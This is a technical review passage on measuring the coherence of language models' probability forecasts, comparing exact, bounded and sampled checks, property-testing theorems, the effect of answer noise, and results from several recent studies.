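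Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4's forecasts on fixed sets of questions, counting a violation larger than 0.2 as a failure. The model's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8 in 10.9 percent of 175 pairs. It failed the test of Bayes' rule on 58.8 percent of 51 tuples, but with so few tuples the 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 71 percent. The tuples also weren't a random sample, because they were built from pairs of events chosen to be neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause. The two failure rates aren't comparable, because the violation of Bayes' rule was measured as the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A). A difference of 0.04 was therefore enough to reach the threshold of 0.2.

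Fluri and colleagues expect that failures in stronger models may become so rare that only a guided search can find them. They also warn that finding no failures doesn't mean there are none.

### When a small sample is enough

In some problems, a small random sample reveals the state of the whole. Property testing, a branch of computer science, studies these problems. *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025) compares it to election polling. A property tester inspects a small part of an object and must distinguish objects that have a property from those that are far from having it. If an object narrowly lacks the property, the tester may give either answer.

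One such property is whether a list of claims can all be true together. Suppose each claim involves r of n yes-or-no variables, and let OPT be the largest number of claims that any assignment makes true. Alon, Fernandez De La Vega and colleagues (2003), in *Random sampling and approximation of MAX-CSPs*, proved that a tester can estimate this number from q variables chosen at random, using only the claims that involve no other variables. If OPT(q) is the largest number of those claims that can be true together, then with high probability

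$$\left|\frac{\text{OPT}(q)}{q^r}-\frac{\text{OPT}}{n^r}\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The required q grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/ε⁴ and doesn't depend on n.

The sample shouldn't look much worse than the whole, because the best overall assignment makes about the same share of claims true in both. It is harder to show that the sample doesn't look much better, since a different assignment might fit only those few claims. In *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) show this by guessing the values of a small set of "seed" variables and then setting the others, in stages, to whatever fits the guess best. This produces a short list of assignments that includes one close to the best for a typical sample. For any given assignment, the share of claims it makes true in a random sample is very unlikely to be far from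 its share in the whole. Because the list is short, a large gap is unlikely for any assignment on it.

To estimate from a sample of variables the largest share of claims that can be true together, the claims must be dense, meaning they cover a constant fraction of all possible groups of r variables. Suppose the panel has 300 cities, and for every pair there is a claim that it will rain in exactly one of the two. At most 22,500 of the 44,850 claims can be true, or 50.2 percent, which happens when it rains in half the cities. For any ten cities, at most 25 of the 45 claims can be true, or 55.6 percent. For 20 cities the figure is 52.6 percent, so even a small sample gives a good estimate.

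Now suppose the cities form 100 separate groups of three, with claims only about pairs within a group. At most two of the three claims in each group can be true. If a model gives every claim probability 1, a bettor can sell it a third of a ticket on each claim in one group, collect 1 and pay out at most 2/3, for an arbitrage profit of 1/3. Yet a random sample of ten cities contains a complete group only about 0.3 percent of the time, and in all other samples the claims can all be true together. Gishboliner and Shapira use the same pattern, a graph made of separate triangles, to show why a related sampling result requires many connections.

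The theorem still holds here, but its guarantee isn't useful. When ε is 0.01, its error of εn² is 900 claims, and there are only 300 claims in total.

Choosing the sample more cleverly can't solve this in general. Bogdanov, Obata and Trevisan showed in 2002 that when each variable appears in only a limited number of claims, some problems, such as deciding whether three-variable clauses can all be true together, require any tester to look up a number of claims proportional to n. Fei (2025), in *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries*, extended this to a broad class that includes every constraint problem known to be NP-hard. The result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

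Even for dense claims, the required sample can be larger than a typical panel. With ε = 0.1, log(1/ε)/ε⁴ is about 23,000, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Fewer variables are enough if the tester only needs to distinguish claims that can all be true from claims that are far from it. Blais and Seth (2024) proved in *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas with Applications in Property Testing* that the number then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

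### Extending the result to probabilities

These theorems apply directly when a model gives every claim probability 1, since coherence is then the same as satisfiability. No published version appears to cover probabilities in general. *Property Testing of Joint Distributions using Conditional Samples* (2017) concerns a different problem, in which the tester draws outcomes from a distribution that is unknown but guaranteed to exist.

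One partial test uses covariances. The covariance of two events is their joint probability minus the product of their individual probabilities, and the covariance of an event with itself is its variance. The sum of a full table of covariances is the variance of the number of events that happen, so it can't be negative. In the earlier example, where three cities have probability 0.5 each and every pair has probability 0, the sum is 3 × 0.25 − 6 × 0.25 = −0.75, so the answers are incoherent.

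In a coherent panel, every weighted sum of the events must also have a variance of at least zero. A table with this property is called positive semidefinite. Bakshi, Chepurko and Jayaram (2020), in *Testing Positive Semi-Definiteness via Random Submatrices*, showed that a tester can detect tables that are far from positive semidefinite by examining randomly chosen rows and the matching columns. A table is far from positive semidefinite if repairing it would require squared changes that add up to at least εn². Their tester needed a number of rows roughly proportional to 1/ε². Nenadov and Verlinde (2026), in *Positive semidefiniteness of random submatrices*, reduced this to a number proportional to 1/ε.

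Passing this test doesn't establish coherence, even when the tester checks the whole table. If the joint probability for each pair of the three cities is 0.15 instead of 0, the table is positive semidefinite. But the probability of rain in at least one city would be at least 1.5 − 0.45 = 1.05, which is impossible. The definition of distance also makes small contradictions hard to find. Even if a model gave each of 100 cities a probability of 0.5 and each pair a joint probability of 0, ε would be only about 0.06. One bad triple among 100 otherwise coherent cities would give a far smaller ε.

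A more general result covers any hereditary property, meaning one that an object keeps when parts of it are removed. *On the testability and repair of hereditary hypergraph properties* (Austin and Tao, 2008) shows that if nearly all small random parts of a large network with coloured links have a hereditary property, changing a small fraction of the links can give the whole network that property. Coherence is hereditary, because removing events can't create a contradiction. If we colour each event and each pair of events by its stated probability, rounded to a whole percentage, the theorem appears to apply to coherence within rounding error.

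This would show that a fixed sample size is enough in principle, but it could be enormous. According to Gishboliner and Shapira, the known upper bounds for general hereditary properties grow at least as fast as a tower of powers of 2 that gets taller as ε shrinks. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which has almost 20,000 digits. The conclusion would also be only approximate. For a panel of 100 events, changing 1 percent of the joint estimates means changing about 50, and the theorem doesn't limit how wrong each of those could be.

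## How can incoherence be told from noise in the answers?

An exact check determines whether a given set of probabilities is coherent. But if a model's answers vary from run to run, another set from the same model could get the opposite result.

### A coherent model that fails

Suppose a tester asks a model 16 times whether it will rain in Boston tomorrow, 16 times whether it will stay dry, and uses the frequency of "yes" as the probability. The model is perfectly coherent and says "yes" half the time to each question. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is √(0.25/16) = 0.125 for each frequency. For their sum it is

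$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{16}+\frac{0.25}{16}}\approx 0.18.$$

The two frequencies should add up to 1, but their sum is off by 0.14 on average and equals exactly 1 in only 14 percent of tests. In the other 86 percent, an exact check would classify this coherent model as incoherent.

Extra runs reduce noise slowly, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A gap of 0.1 equals two standard errors at 200 runs per question. Even then, if the true gap were 0.1, the measured gap would exceed that threshold only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it takes about 400 runs per question. A gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors only at 20,000 runs.

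Stated probabilities can vary much less than yes-or-no answers, since a model that is unsure can state 0.5 every time instead of choosing between "yes" and "no". *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system based on GPT-5.4 five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five answers to a question averaged 0.041. With that much noise, a gap of 0.1 exceeds two standard errors after two runs per question, but a gap of 0.01 takes about 135 runs per question.

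Asking for several estimates in one call takes fewer calls than repeated runs, but it doesn't replace them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. In one call the model gave five estimates between 0.5 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent. It gave 2 percent in another call that asked for a single number. The five estimates are not independent, because the model generated each later one with the earlier ones in its context, so dividing their spread by √5 doesn't give a valid standard error.

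### Why noise makes a model look less coherent

Random errors don't cancel when a tester averages arbitrage profits, because a profit can't be negative. Suppose a model gives 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain on one run, then 0.4 and 0.5 on the next. Each pair allows an arbitrage profit of 0.05, so the average profit is 0.05. But the answers average to 0.5 and 0.5, which allow no profit.

The same thing happens with any panel of unconditional estimates. If two sets of answers each lie within 0.05 of a coherent set, their average lies within 0.05 of the average of those coherent sets, which is also coherent. The average answers therefore can't be more incoherent than the original sets are on average. This property is called convexity, and it means that noise biases measured incoherence upward.

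The table shows how large the bias is for rain and no rain when the true probabilities are close to one half. The gap is how far the sum of the two frequencies is from 1.

| Runs per question | Standard error of the sum | Average measured gap if the true gap is 0 | Average measured gap if the true gap is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
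| 800 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With 16 runs, the coherent model and the incoherent one look almost the same.

The bias also grows with the size of the panel, because the best bet is on whichever answers have the largest errors. For one event and its negation at 16 runs each, the coherent model's average arbitrage profit is 0.07, half the gap. For a panel of 100 unrelated events and their negations, it is about 0.24. A tester who finds more incoherence in a larger panel should first work out how much of the increase would come from noise.

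Keeping the signs of the gaps avoids the bias. If a tester averages the sum minus 1 over many events, random errors cancel. But real errors in opposite directions cancel too, so a model whose probabilities add up to 1.1 on half the events and 0.9 on the other half would get a perfect score.

### Averaging the answers first

The better remedy is to average repeated answers to each question before running the check. This reduces the noise and the bias it causes, but the check then measures the coherence of the averages rather than of single answers. Conflicting single answers are still a problem for someone who asks each question only once, even if the averages are coherent. Repeated elicitation, which Andrews and Sarkar also use, lets a tester report results for both single answers and averages.

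Averaging two coherent sets of estimates can give an incoherent set if they include a conditional estimate, as the earlier example of non-convexity showed. A model whose estimates differ from run to run could therefore fail the product rule on its averages even if its estimates are coherent in every run.

Repeating a question doesn't remove rounding errors. Suppose a model assigns six candidates equal probabilities of winning an election but rounds its answers to the nearest 5 percent. It gives each candidate 0.15 instead of 0.167, for a total of 0.90, and may do so a hundred times in a row. The arbitrage profit is 0.10/6, or about 0.017, which is below the 0.025 that such rounding can produce. The tester therefore can't conclude that the model's unrounded probabilities are incoherent.

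Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model more likely to repeat its answer to the same question, but the answer may still change when the question is reworded. Potash corrected for this by subtracting the noise from rewording, which leaves the persistent residual.

### False alarms over thousands of tests

One incoherent tuple proves the whole panel incoherent only if the answers are fixed. With noisy answers, a coherent model will fail some tests by chance. If each test has a 1 percent false alarm rate, the model will fail about 50 of 5,000 tests.

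The tester can compare the number of failures with the number that noise would produce. If 400 of the 5,000 tests fail when only 50 would be expected from noise, the model is almost certainly incoherent, although the tester can't tell which failures are genuine. Retesting those 400 tuples in fresh sessions would rule out most of the false alarms, because only about one in a hundred would fail again. The new answers also give a less biased estimate of the size of each contradiction, since the tester picked these tuples partly because their errors happened to be large.

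A stricter approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. Potash used it when he compared seven models in 21 pairs. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 tests at 5 percent, a gap would have to exceed about 4.4 standard errors instead of 2. Detecting a gap of the same size would then take about five times as many runs.

### A test against a forecaster who samples

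Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. They imagine a coherent forecaster who simulates the world n times for each question and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event happens. If the forecaster reused one set of simulations for every question, the answers would stay coherent, as with the fixed list of scenarios described earlier. Running new simulations for each question adds a random error with variance p(1 − p)/n to an answer whose true value is p.

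For an event and its negation, with answers x and y, the metric divides the gap by a quantity proportional to its standard error:

$$v=\frac{|x+y-1|}{\sqrt{x(1-x)+y(1-y)+0.001}}.$$

The formula uses the model's own answers in place of the unknown true probabilities, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A tuple fails if v exceeds 2.58/√n, which gives a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400, so the threshold is 0.129. The answers 0.5 and 0.59 just pass, at 0.128, while 0.5 and 0.6 fail, at 0.143. The answers 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.30 because the imaginary forecaster's answers would vary much less near 0 and 1.

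The product rule needs a different denominator. If a model gives a for A, b for B given A, and c for both, an error in b moves the product ab by only a times as much. The metric is therefore

$$v=\frac{|ab-c|}{\sqrt{a^2\,b(1-b)+b^2\,a(1-a)+c(1-c)+0.001}}.$$

The answers 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 from the earlier example score 0.16 and fail.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed each of the ten checks more often under the frequentist metric than under the logarithmic market metric, on both sets of questions, even though the frequentist metric allows for noise. On the website questions, its failure rate on the But check rose from 60 to 79 percent. The two thresholds don't match exactly, since for small gaps on Negation the frequentist threshold of 0.129 corresponds to a market metric of about 0.008, slightly below the market threshold of 0.01. The frequentist metric was also more closely related to accuracy. Combined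 over the ten checks, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.85 on the website questions and 0.66 on the news questions, compared with 0.62 and 0.49 for the market metric, though again with at most fourteen forecasters.

The main limitation is that n = 400, as Paleka and colleagues make clear, sets how strict the test is and does not estimate any model's noise. For probabilities near one half, it allows each answer a standard deviation of 0.025. A coherent forecaster as noisy as the GPT-5.4 system, with a standard deviation of 0.041, would fail Negation about 12 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. o1-mini failed Negation on 61 percent of the website tuples, and a coherent forecaster would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 to fail that often by chance. o1-mini also failed Paraphrase 61 percent of the time, as one would expect if unstable answers caused most of its failures.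 Asking it the same questions repeatedly would have settled whether they did, but Paleka and colleagues left measuring a forecaster's own noise to future work.

### Stated, token-based and sampled confidence

Matta and colleagues compared the three kinds of elicitation described earlier by measuring a model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions. For sampled confidence, the model answered each question 16 times at temperature 0.5, and a judge model grouped answers with the same meaning. The model's confidence in an answer was the share of the 16 runs that fell in that answer's group.

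The table gives the main results for the Qwen reasoning model. Calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5.

| | Stated | Token-based | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of total confidence from 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Average violation of the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
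| Questions violating entailment | 4.9% | – | 31.0% |
| Average change when reworded | 0.025 | – | 0.163 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Discrimination | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The distance of 5.055 arose because the model often gave several different answers over the 16 runs and was nearly certain of each. The sampled method's zero is meaningless because the answers' shares of the runs always add up to 1. If 7 runs give "Lyon", 5 give "Marseille" and 4 give "Nice", the shares are 7/16, 5/16 and 4/16. A model that answered with random cities would also score zero. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this and include the result only as a baseline. The rain example did test coherence, because its two frequencies came from separate runs.

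The entailment test compared two-step questions with their second steps. For example, a model might be asked where the director of *Fight Club* was born, and separately where David Fincher was born. The second step should be easier, so Matta and colleagues counted a violation if the model's most frequent answer to the full question had a larger share than its most frequent answer to the second step. Stated confidence rarely failed the test because it clustered near 1.

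Noise could account for much of the 31 percent. Suppose a coherent model gives its most likely answer 70 percent of the time on the full question and 75 percent of the time on the second step. With 16 runs of each, that answer will appear more often on the full question than on the second step about 30 percent of the time. If both true frequencies were 70 percent, this would happen 42 percent of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the drops in confidence as substantial as well as frequent, but the violation rate counts a drop of one run in 16 the same as a drop of ten.

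The average violation of the product rule, 0.257, is harder to attribute to noise. With 16 runs per question, noise alone would produce an average of at most about 0.14.

Matta and colleagues argue that the violations aren't sampling noise because they didn't shrink with more runs. When they compared 4, 8 and 16 runs on six models, the average difference between rewordings rose from 0.438 to 0.508. Noise alone would have made it fall, so the rise is good evidence that rewording changes how often these models give each answer. But the comparison doesn't cover entailment or the product rule.

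Both of those tests can also count a coherent model as incoherent because it is wrong about the first step, and more runs wouldn't fix this. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that a film's director is a famous Spaniard, and so answers "Spain" 90 percent of the time when asked where the director was born. The real director is obscure, and when the question supplies his name, the model is split evenly between two countries. The share of its most common answer falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which counts as a violation, although one distribution could produce both sets of answers. The 31 percent therefore can't be read as the share of questions on which the model contradicts itself.

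Results for other models are too imprecise to rank them. The violation rate was 40 percent for LLaMA-3-8B and 28 percent for LLaMA-3.3-70B, with standard errors of 8 and 7 percentage points, which imply that each rate came from only 35 to 40 questions. The standard errors account only for the choice of questions, not for the bias from using 16 runs.

Measuring a model's confidence by sampling also relies on sampling faithfulness, the assumption that the frequencies of its answers match its beliefs. Temperature changes these frequencies, so if they match at a temperature of 0.5, they generally won't at 1. More runs give a more precise estimate of the frequencies but don't show whether the frequencies match the model's beliefs.

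### Noise that doesn't average out

So far, noise has meant errors that cancel over many runs. Psychologists have proposed another kind of noise to explain human probability judgments, and Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two LLaMA-2 models. Those models are now outdated, but the explanation could apply to newer ones.

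Zhu and Griffiths asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One such sum is P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B). As in earlier studies of people, the average sum depended on how many terms were added and how many were subtracted. It was near zero when the numbers were equal, positive with one extra added term, and about twice as large with two. Errors that cancel out would have left all these averages near zero. The incoherence persisted at temperature 0 and was only slightly greater at temperature 1.

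According to one theory, probability theory plus noise, a person estimates a probability by drawing examples from memory and sometimes misreads one. If the true value is θ and each example has a 10 percent chance of being misread, the average answer is

$$0.9\,\theta+0.1\,(1-\theta)=0.8\,\theta+0.1.$$

This pulls every answer towards one half. True values of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B" become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the first two add up to 0.10 more than the third, when they should equal it. Asking again won't help, because the average answer is also wrong. The probabilities of an event and its negation still add up to 1, so the Negation check would not detect this kind of incoherence.

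The rival theory, the Bayesian Sampler, assumes that people read the examples correctly but combine them with a prior expectation that probabilities are moderate. With N examples and a prior of strength β, the average answer is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

For N = 8 and β = 1, this is again 0.8θ + 0.1, so average answers can't distinguish the theories.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at temperature 1. Answers varied most when their average was near one half and least when it was near 0 or 1, as they do in people. Both theories predict this pattern, and so does Paleka and colleagues' simulating forecaster. The pattern is weak evidence for any of the three, because answers that average 0.02 can't vary much without going below zero. Zhu and Griffiths concede that their data don't distinguish between the two theories. They prefer the Bayesian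 Sampler because training a model to predict the next word can be seen as a form of Bayesian inference, but this argument relies on an assumption that they admit may not hold for individual tokens.

The theories do differ on events whose underlying probability in the model is zero. With the numbers above, the Bayesian Sampler predicts an answer of 0.1 every time, because none of the eight examples contains the event. Under the misreading theory, the answers also average 0.1 but have a standard deviation of about 0.11, because the number of misread examples varies. Repeated questions about near-impossible events could therefore help tell the theories apart.

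In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked the small model Gemma-2-9b about dice rolls with known probabilities. Its answers for an event and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sums were off by an average of 0.13 in one set of questions and 0.14 in another, with no correction for noise. Dividing each answer by the pair's total removed nearly all the incoherence but slightly increased the average squared error, from 0.060 to 0.065 in the first set. This increase is consistent with the theorem about the nearest coherent forecast, because dividing by the total doesn't generally give the nearest coherent pair. Potash (2026) corrected for noise from rewording and still found persistent incoherence in four of seven models, so noise that averages out doesn't fully explain the incoherence in those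 four.

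## How do the methods compare in accuracy, cost and coverage?

Andrews and Sarkar's September 2026 study of stock returns is the most complete exact test of language models so far. It used 365,100 queries to test 15 models on 100 stock-days. Its basic panel consists of the 14 events described earlier, which concern one stock's next-day return. The largest panel covers four days, which gives 4⁴ = 256 atoms, and adds combinations such as "up on the first day and down on the third".

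The table shows where the queries went. The counts follow from the published design and add up to the reported total.

| Experiment | Questions per panel | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One stock, next day, GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 7,000 |
| The same panel, 14 other models | 14 | 19,600 |
| Two stocks, next day | 44 | 22,000 |
| One stock over two, three and four days | 52, 122 and 248 | 211,000 |
| Extra information or instructions (four versions) | 14 | 28,000 |
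| Irrelevant notes (seven versions) | 14 | 49,000 |
| Several questions per query (three versions) | 14 | 7,500 |
| Returns two, five and ten years ahead | 14 | 21,000 |

Nearly 95 percent of the queries went to GPT-OSS-120B, which answered every question five times. The other models answered only the basic panel, once. Going from two days to four multiplies the number of questions by almost five, but even a linear program with 256 atoms is very small. At this size, getting the answers takes far more computation than checking them.

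### Fifteen models on the same panel

Mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.0021 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundred times as much. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for their main experiments partly because it had seemed particularly coherent in early exploration on other data, so its low figure isn't typical.

The more coherent models also forecast better. Across fifteen models, the rank correlation between arbitrage profit and Brier score was 0.91. The usual approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.97, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because the models aren't independent (five are versions of Claude).

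Some of this relationship follows from arithmetic. If the arbitrage profit is 0.1994, making the answers coherent means changing at least one of them by 0.1994 or more. The nearest coherent answers would therefore lower the total squared penalty by at least 0.1994², or about 0.040, whatever the stock did. That averages 0.0028 per event over 14 events. The Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, so incoherence alone raises the score by at least about 15 percent of that range.

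Coherence distinguished the models much better than accuracy did. The 95 percent interval for the difference in arbitrage profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with only 32 pairs for the difference in Brier score.

The subject helps explain this, since next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. A forecaster who correctly assumed a bell curve with the displayed standard deviation would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Accuracy might separate models better on subjects where some models have much more relevant information than others. The training data of some of the other models may also include the returns they were forecasting, which would weaken the accuracy comparison but not the coherence comparison. A model that had memorized the returns would have an excellent Brier score, and its arbitrage profit would correctly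 be zero.

### What a narrower panel misses

Andrews and Sarkar found that adding joint events for two stocks increased the profit by 0.0024, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0020 to 0.0030. They calculated the profit with and without the joint events from the same answers, so the increase is what a tester would miss by checking each stock separately, even with an exact check.

Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were related, to separate the effect of richer relations from that of extra answers. Both kinds of set included four events, one for each range that stock A's return could fall in. A "linked" set added four joint events that divide up one of those ranges, such as A falling below −1 together with each possible range for stock B. These four joint probabilities must add up to the probability that A falls below −1. A "dispersed"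 set added one joint event from each of A's ranges, so it never included all four joint probabilities needed for such a sum.

The mean profit was 0.00097 higher for linked sets than for dispersed ones. The difference was 0.0021 in a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks, and both intervals exclude zero.

### How much the prompt matters

An exact check is exact only about the answers it receives, and small changes to the prompt altered GPT-OSS-120B's coherence considerably.

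The model became more coherent when it was given a count of how many of the past 60 returns fell in each range, but much less coherent when it was told to count them itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply judgment. Naming the company raised the arbitrage profit a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

Andrews and Sarkar also inserted notes that should not have affected coherence. At least six of the seven significantly increased incoherence, including remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 percent. The largest increases came from notes saying that the user was "feeling really optimistic" or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. Such notes could raise the arbitrage profit about tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar concede that a note expressing optimism might reasonably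 change a forecast, but the forecasts for related events should then change together.

Averaging the model's answers over five runs helped only modestly, because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the incoherence in the basic test is therefore not due to random variation between runs.

Grouping the questions made more difference. Asking about an event and its complement in one query lowered the profit, but pairing events that weren't nested raised it. Asking for all 14 probabilities at once nearly eliminated the profit.

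Putting related questions in one request doesn't make every model's probabilities more coherent. Li and colleagues sent the commercial model Jev ten related questions in a single request. The probabilities of a label and its negation added up to a total that differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, the same as with separate requests. Jev may handle each question in a request independently, but its design isn't public.

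Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they tested only one kind of forecast, that they ran the prompt experiments on only one model, and that the fifteen models might rank differently with another prompt. The last limitation matters because an irrelevant note in the prompt caused a tenfold change, which is large even compared with the differences between models.

### Has anyone compared the methods directly?

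No published study appears to have run exact, bounded and sampled checks on the same answers from a language model. Andrews and Sarkar come close with their two-stock panel, but they compare only exact checks of different widths.

Li and colleagues compared several bounded checks on their three-label items. The table shows the average violation size, calculated from Qwen's token probabilities.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
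|---|---|---|
| A label and its negation add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| The three labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "X or Y" equals the sum of X and Y | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers agree | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| An event is no likelier than one it implies | 0.013 | 0.033 |

The study didn't include an exact check, but its averages are enough to work one out for a typical item. Jev gave an average of 0.380 to "the label is X", 0.674 to "the label is not X" and 0.624 to "the label is Y or Z". Coherent answers would average 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. A bettor who sells a third of a ticket on each label collects 0.380 and pays out 0.333 whichever label is correct, for a profit of 0.047. No other bet on these averages can guarantee more, because the coherent values differ from Jev's by at most 0.047.

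On the same averages, a bettor who can bet only on a label and its negation makes a profit of 0.027. The three-label check therefore finds all the arbitrage profit in the average answers, and the negation check finds a little over half. If the exact profit were computed for each item, it would average at least 0.047 and probably more, because errors that differ between items partly cancel in the averages.

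Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies systems that send related questions to different models and combine the answers. Kotawala made each model's answers to a panel of questions coherent, then picked one of four models at random for each question. The combined answers were incoherent in 94 percent of cases for partitions, 66 percent for negation, 43 percent for "or" questions and 33 percent for "and" questions. With a stronger set of models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the partition figure rose to 98 percent, but the average distance from coherence fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

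Checking each model separately would have missed all of this incoherence. Kotawala proves that separate checks are enough for every possible set of answers only if no logical relation links questions assigned to different models. The experiment doesn't show how well different checks would find incoherence within a model, because Kotawala had already removed it.

### The methods on one constructed panel

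Without a published comparison, we can use a made-up example to show how the methods differ. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in each of 20 cities. For rain in both cities of a pair, it gives 0.25, as if the cities were independent, except that it gives 0 for any two of Boston, New York and Philadelphia, as in the earlier example.

The exact check needs 20 + 190 = 210 answers and finds an arbitrage profit of 1/12, or about 0.083. The bettor gets this profit by placing the six bets described earlier on the three cities and ignoring the other 17.

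He can't guarantee more, because some coherent answers are within 1/12 of the model's. In one example, it rains in exactly one of the three cities with probability 3/4 and in exactly two with probability 1/4, with each city and each pair equally likely. The other 17 cities are independent of these three and of one another. Each of the three cities then has a probability of 5/12 and each pair of them has 1/12, all of which differ from the model's answers by 1/12. The joint probability for one of the three cities and one of the other 17 is 5/24 instead of 1/4, a smaller error, and all the other answers match the model's.

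Checking every pair takes the same 210 answers and finds no incoherence, because two events can each have probability 0.5 and a joint probability of 0. Of the 1,140 triples, only Boston, New York and Philadelphia is incoherent. Any sub-panel that leaves out at least one of those three is coherent, however large it is.

| Check | Answers needed | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, with every atom listed | 210 | One linear program with 1,048,576 atoms | Profit of 0.083 |
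| Exact, with column generation | 210 | Repeated searches for new atoms | Profit of 0.083 |
| All pairs | 210 | 190 small checks | Nothing |
| All triples | 210 | 1,140 small checks | Profit of 0.083 in one triple |
| 50 different random triples | about 126 | 50 small checks | 4.4% chance of finding the fault |
| One random sub-panel of 15 cities | 120 | One linear program with 32,768 atoms | 40% chance of finding the fault |

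A tester who already has all 210 answers has no reason to check only pairs or to sample, because the remaining checks require no more model calls. If the tester can collect only about 120 answers, it is better to use them on one group of cities than on scattered triples, because fifteen cities contain 455 triples and one exact check covers them all. Scattered triples are still better for estimating a failure rate, for the reasons given earlier.

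Sampling works much better when contradictions are common. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0 to rain in both cities of every pair among the first 12 cities, instead of only the first three. Then 220 of the 1,140 triples fail, or 19 percent, and 14 random triples, which need only about 56 answers, have a 95 percent chance of including a failed one. A failed triple proves that the panel is incoherent but understates how incoherent it is, because each one yields a profit of 0.083, while the whole panel yields about 0.123.

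The calculation above treats the answers as exact. If each answer varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.041, as in the GPT-5.4 forecasting system, the profit on the six bets would have a standard deviation of about 0.017. Noise in those six answers would therefore be unlikely to explain a profit of 0.083, although the solver picked them from 210, which makes a profit from noise more likely. To confirm the result, the tester could ask the six questions ten more times. This would take 60 calls, while repeating the whole panel ten times would take 2,100.

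Noise could also make a pair check fail by accident, because 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are exactly at the limit of what is coherent. If the estimates for Boston and New York both came out at 0.52, that pair would allow a profit of 0.013, far below the real profit.

### What each method can establish

The table summarizes the methods in general. Column generation is one way to do an exact check, but it has its own column because its computing needs differ. The first two rows are for the case where the answers are fixed and the tester has the logical relations right.

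| | Exact, all atoms listed | Exact, column generation | Bounded | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pass proves | One distribution fits every answer in the panel | The same; if stopped early, only an upper limit on the profit | The tuples obey the rule tested | Failures are probably rare among tuples of that kind |
| A failure proves | The panel is incoherent, with a known profit | The same; if stopped early, a lower limit on the profit | The panel is incoherent, with at least that tuple's profit | The same, and the sample gives an estimated failure rate |
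| Model calls | One per question in the panel | The same | Usually two to four per tuple, fewer if tuples share questions | Depends on the number of draws, up to the whole panel |
| Computation | Grows with the number of atoms, up to 2ⁿ | Often far less, but slow in the worst case | Very little | Very little for tuples, more for large sub-panels |
| Logic required | Every relation in the panel | The same, but a person can judge atoms as the solver proposes them | Relations within each tuple | Relations within each tuple or sub-panel drawn |
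| Effect of noise | Raises the measured profit, more so in large panels | The same | Raises each gap; many tests bring false alarms | The same, plus sampling error |

Coverage and computing time are separate matters. *Global Coherence* (2026) emphasizes that a contradiction that shows up only in the whole set isn't necessarily hard to compute. For the ten candidates at 11 percent each, adding the ten numbers is enough to show that they total 110 percent.

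### Auditing a fixed panel

Someone who needs to know whether a particular set of forecasts is coherent should use an exact check. If an insurer already has a model's answers about 15 related flood risks and their joint probabilities, checking pairs instead of the whole panel would save only a little computing time. Listing every atom works for up to about 20 unrelated events, and larger panels usually require column generation.

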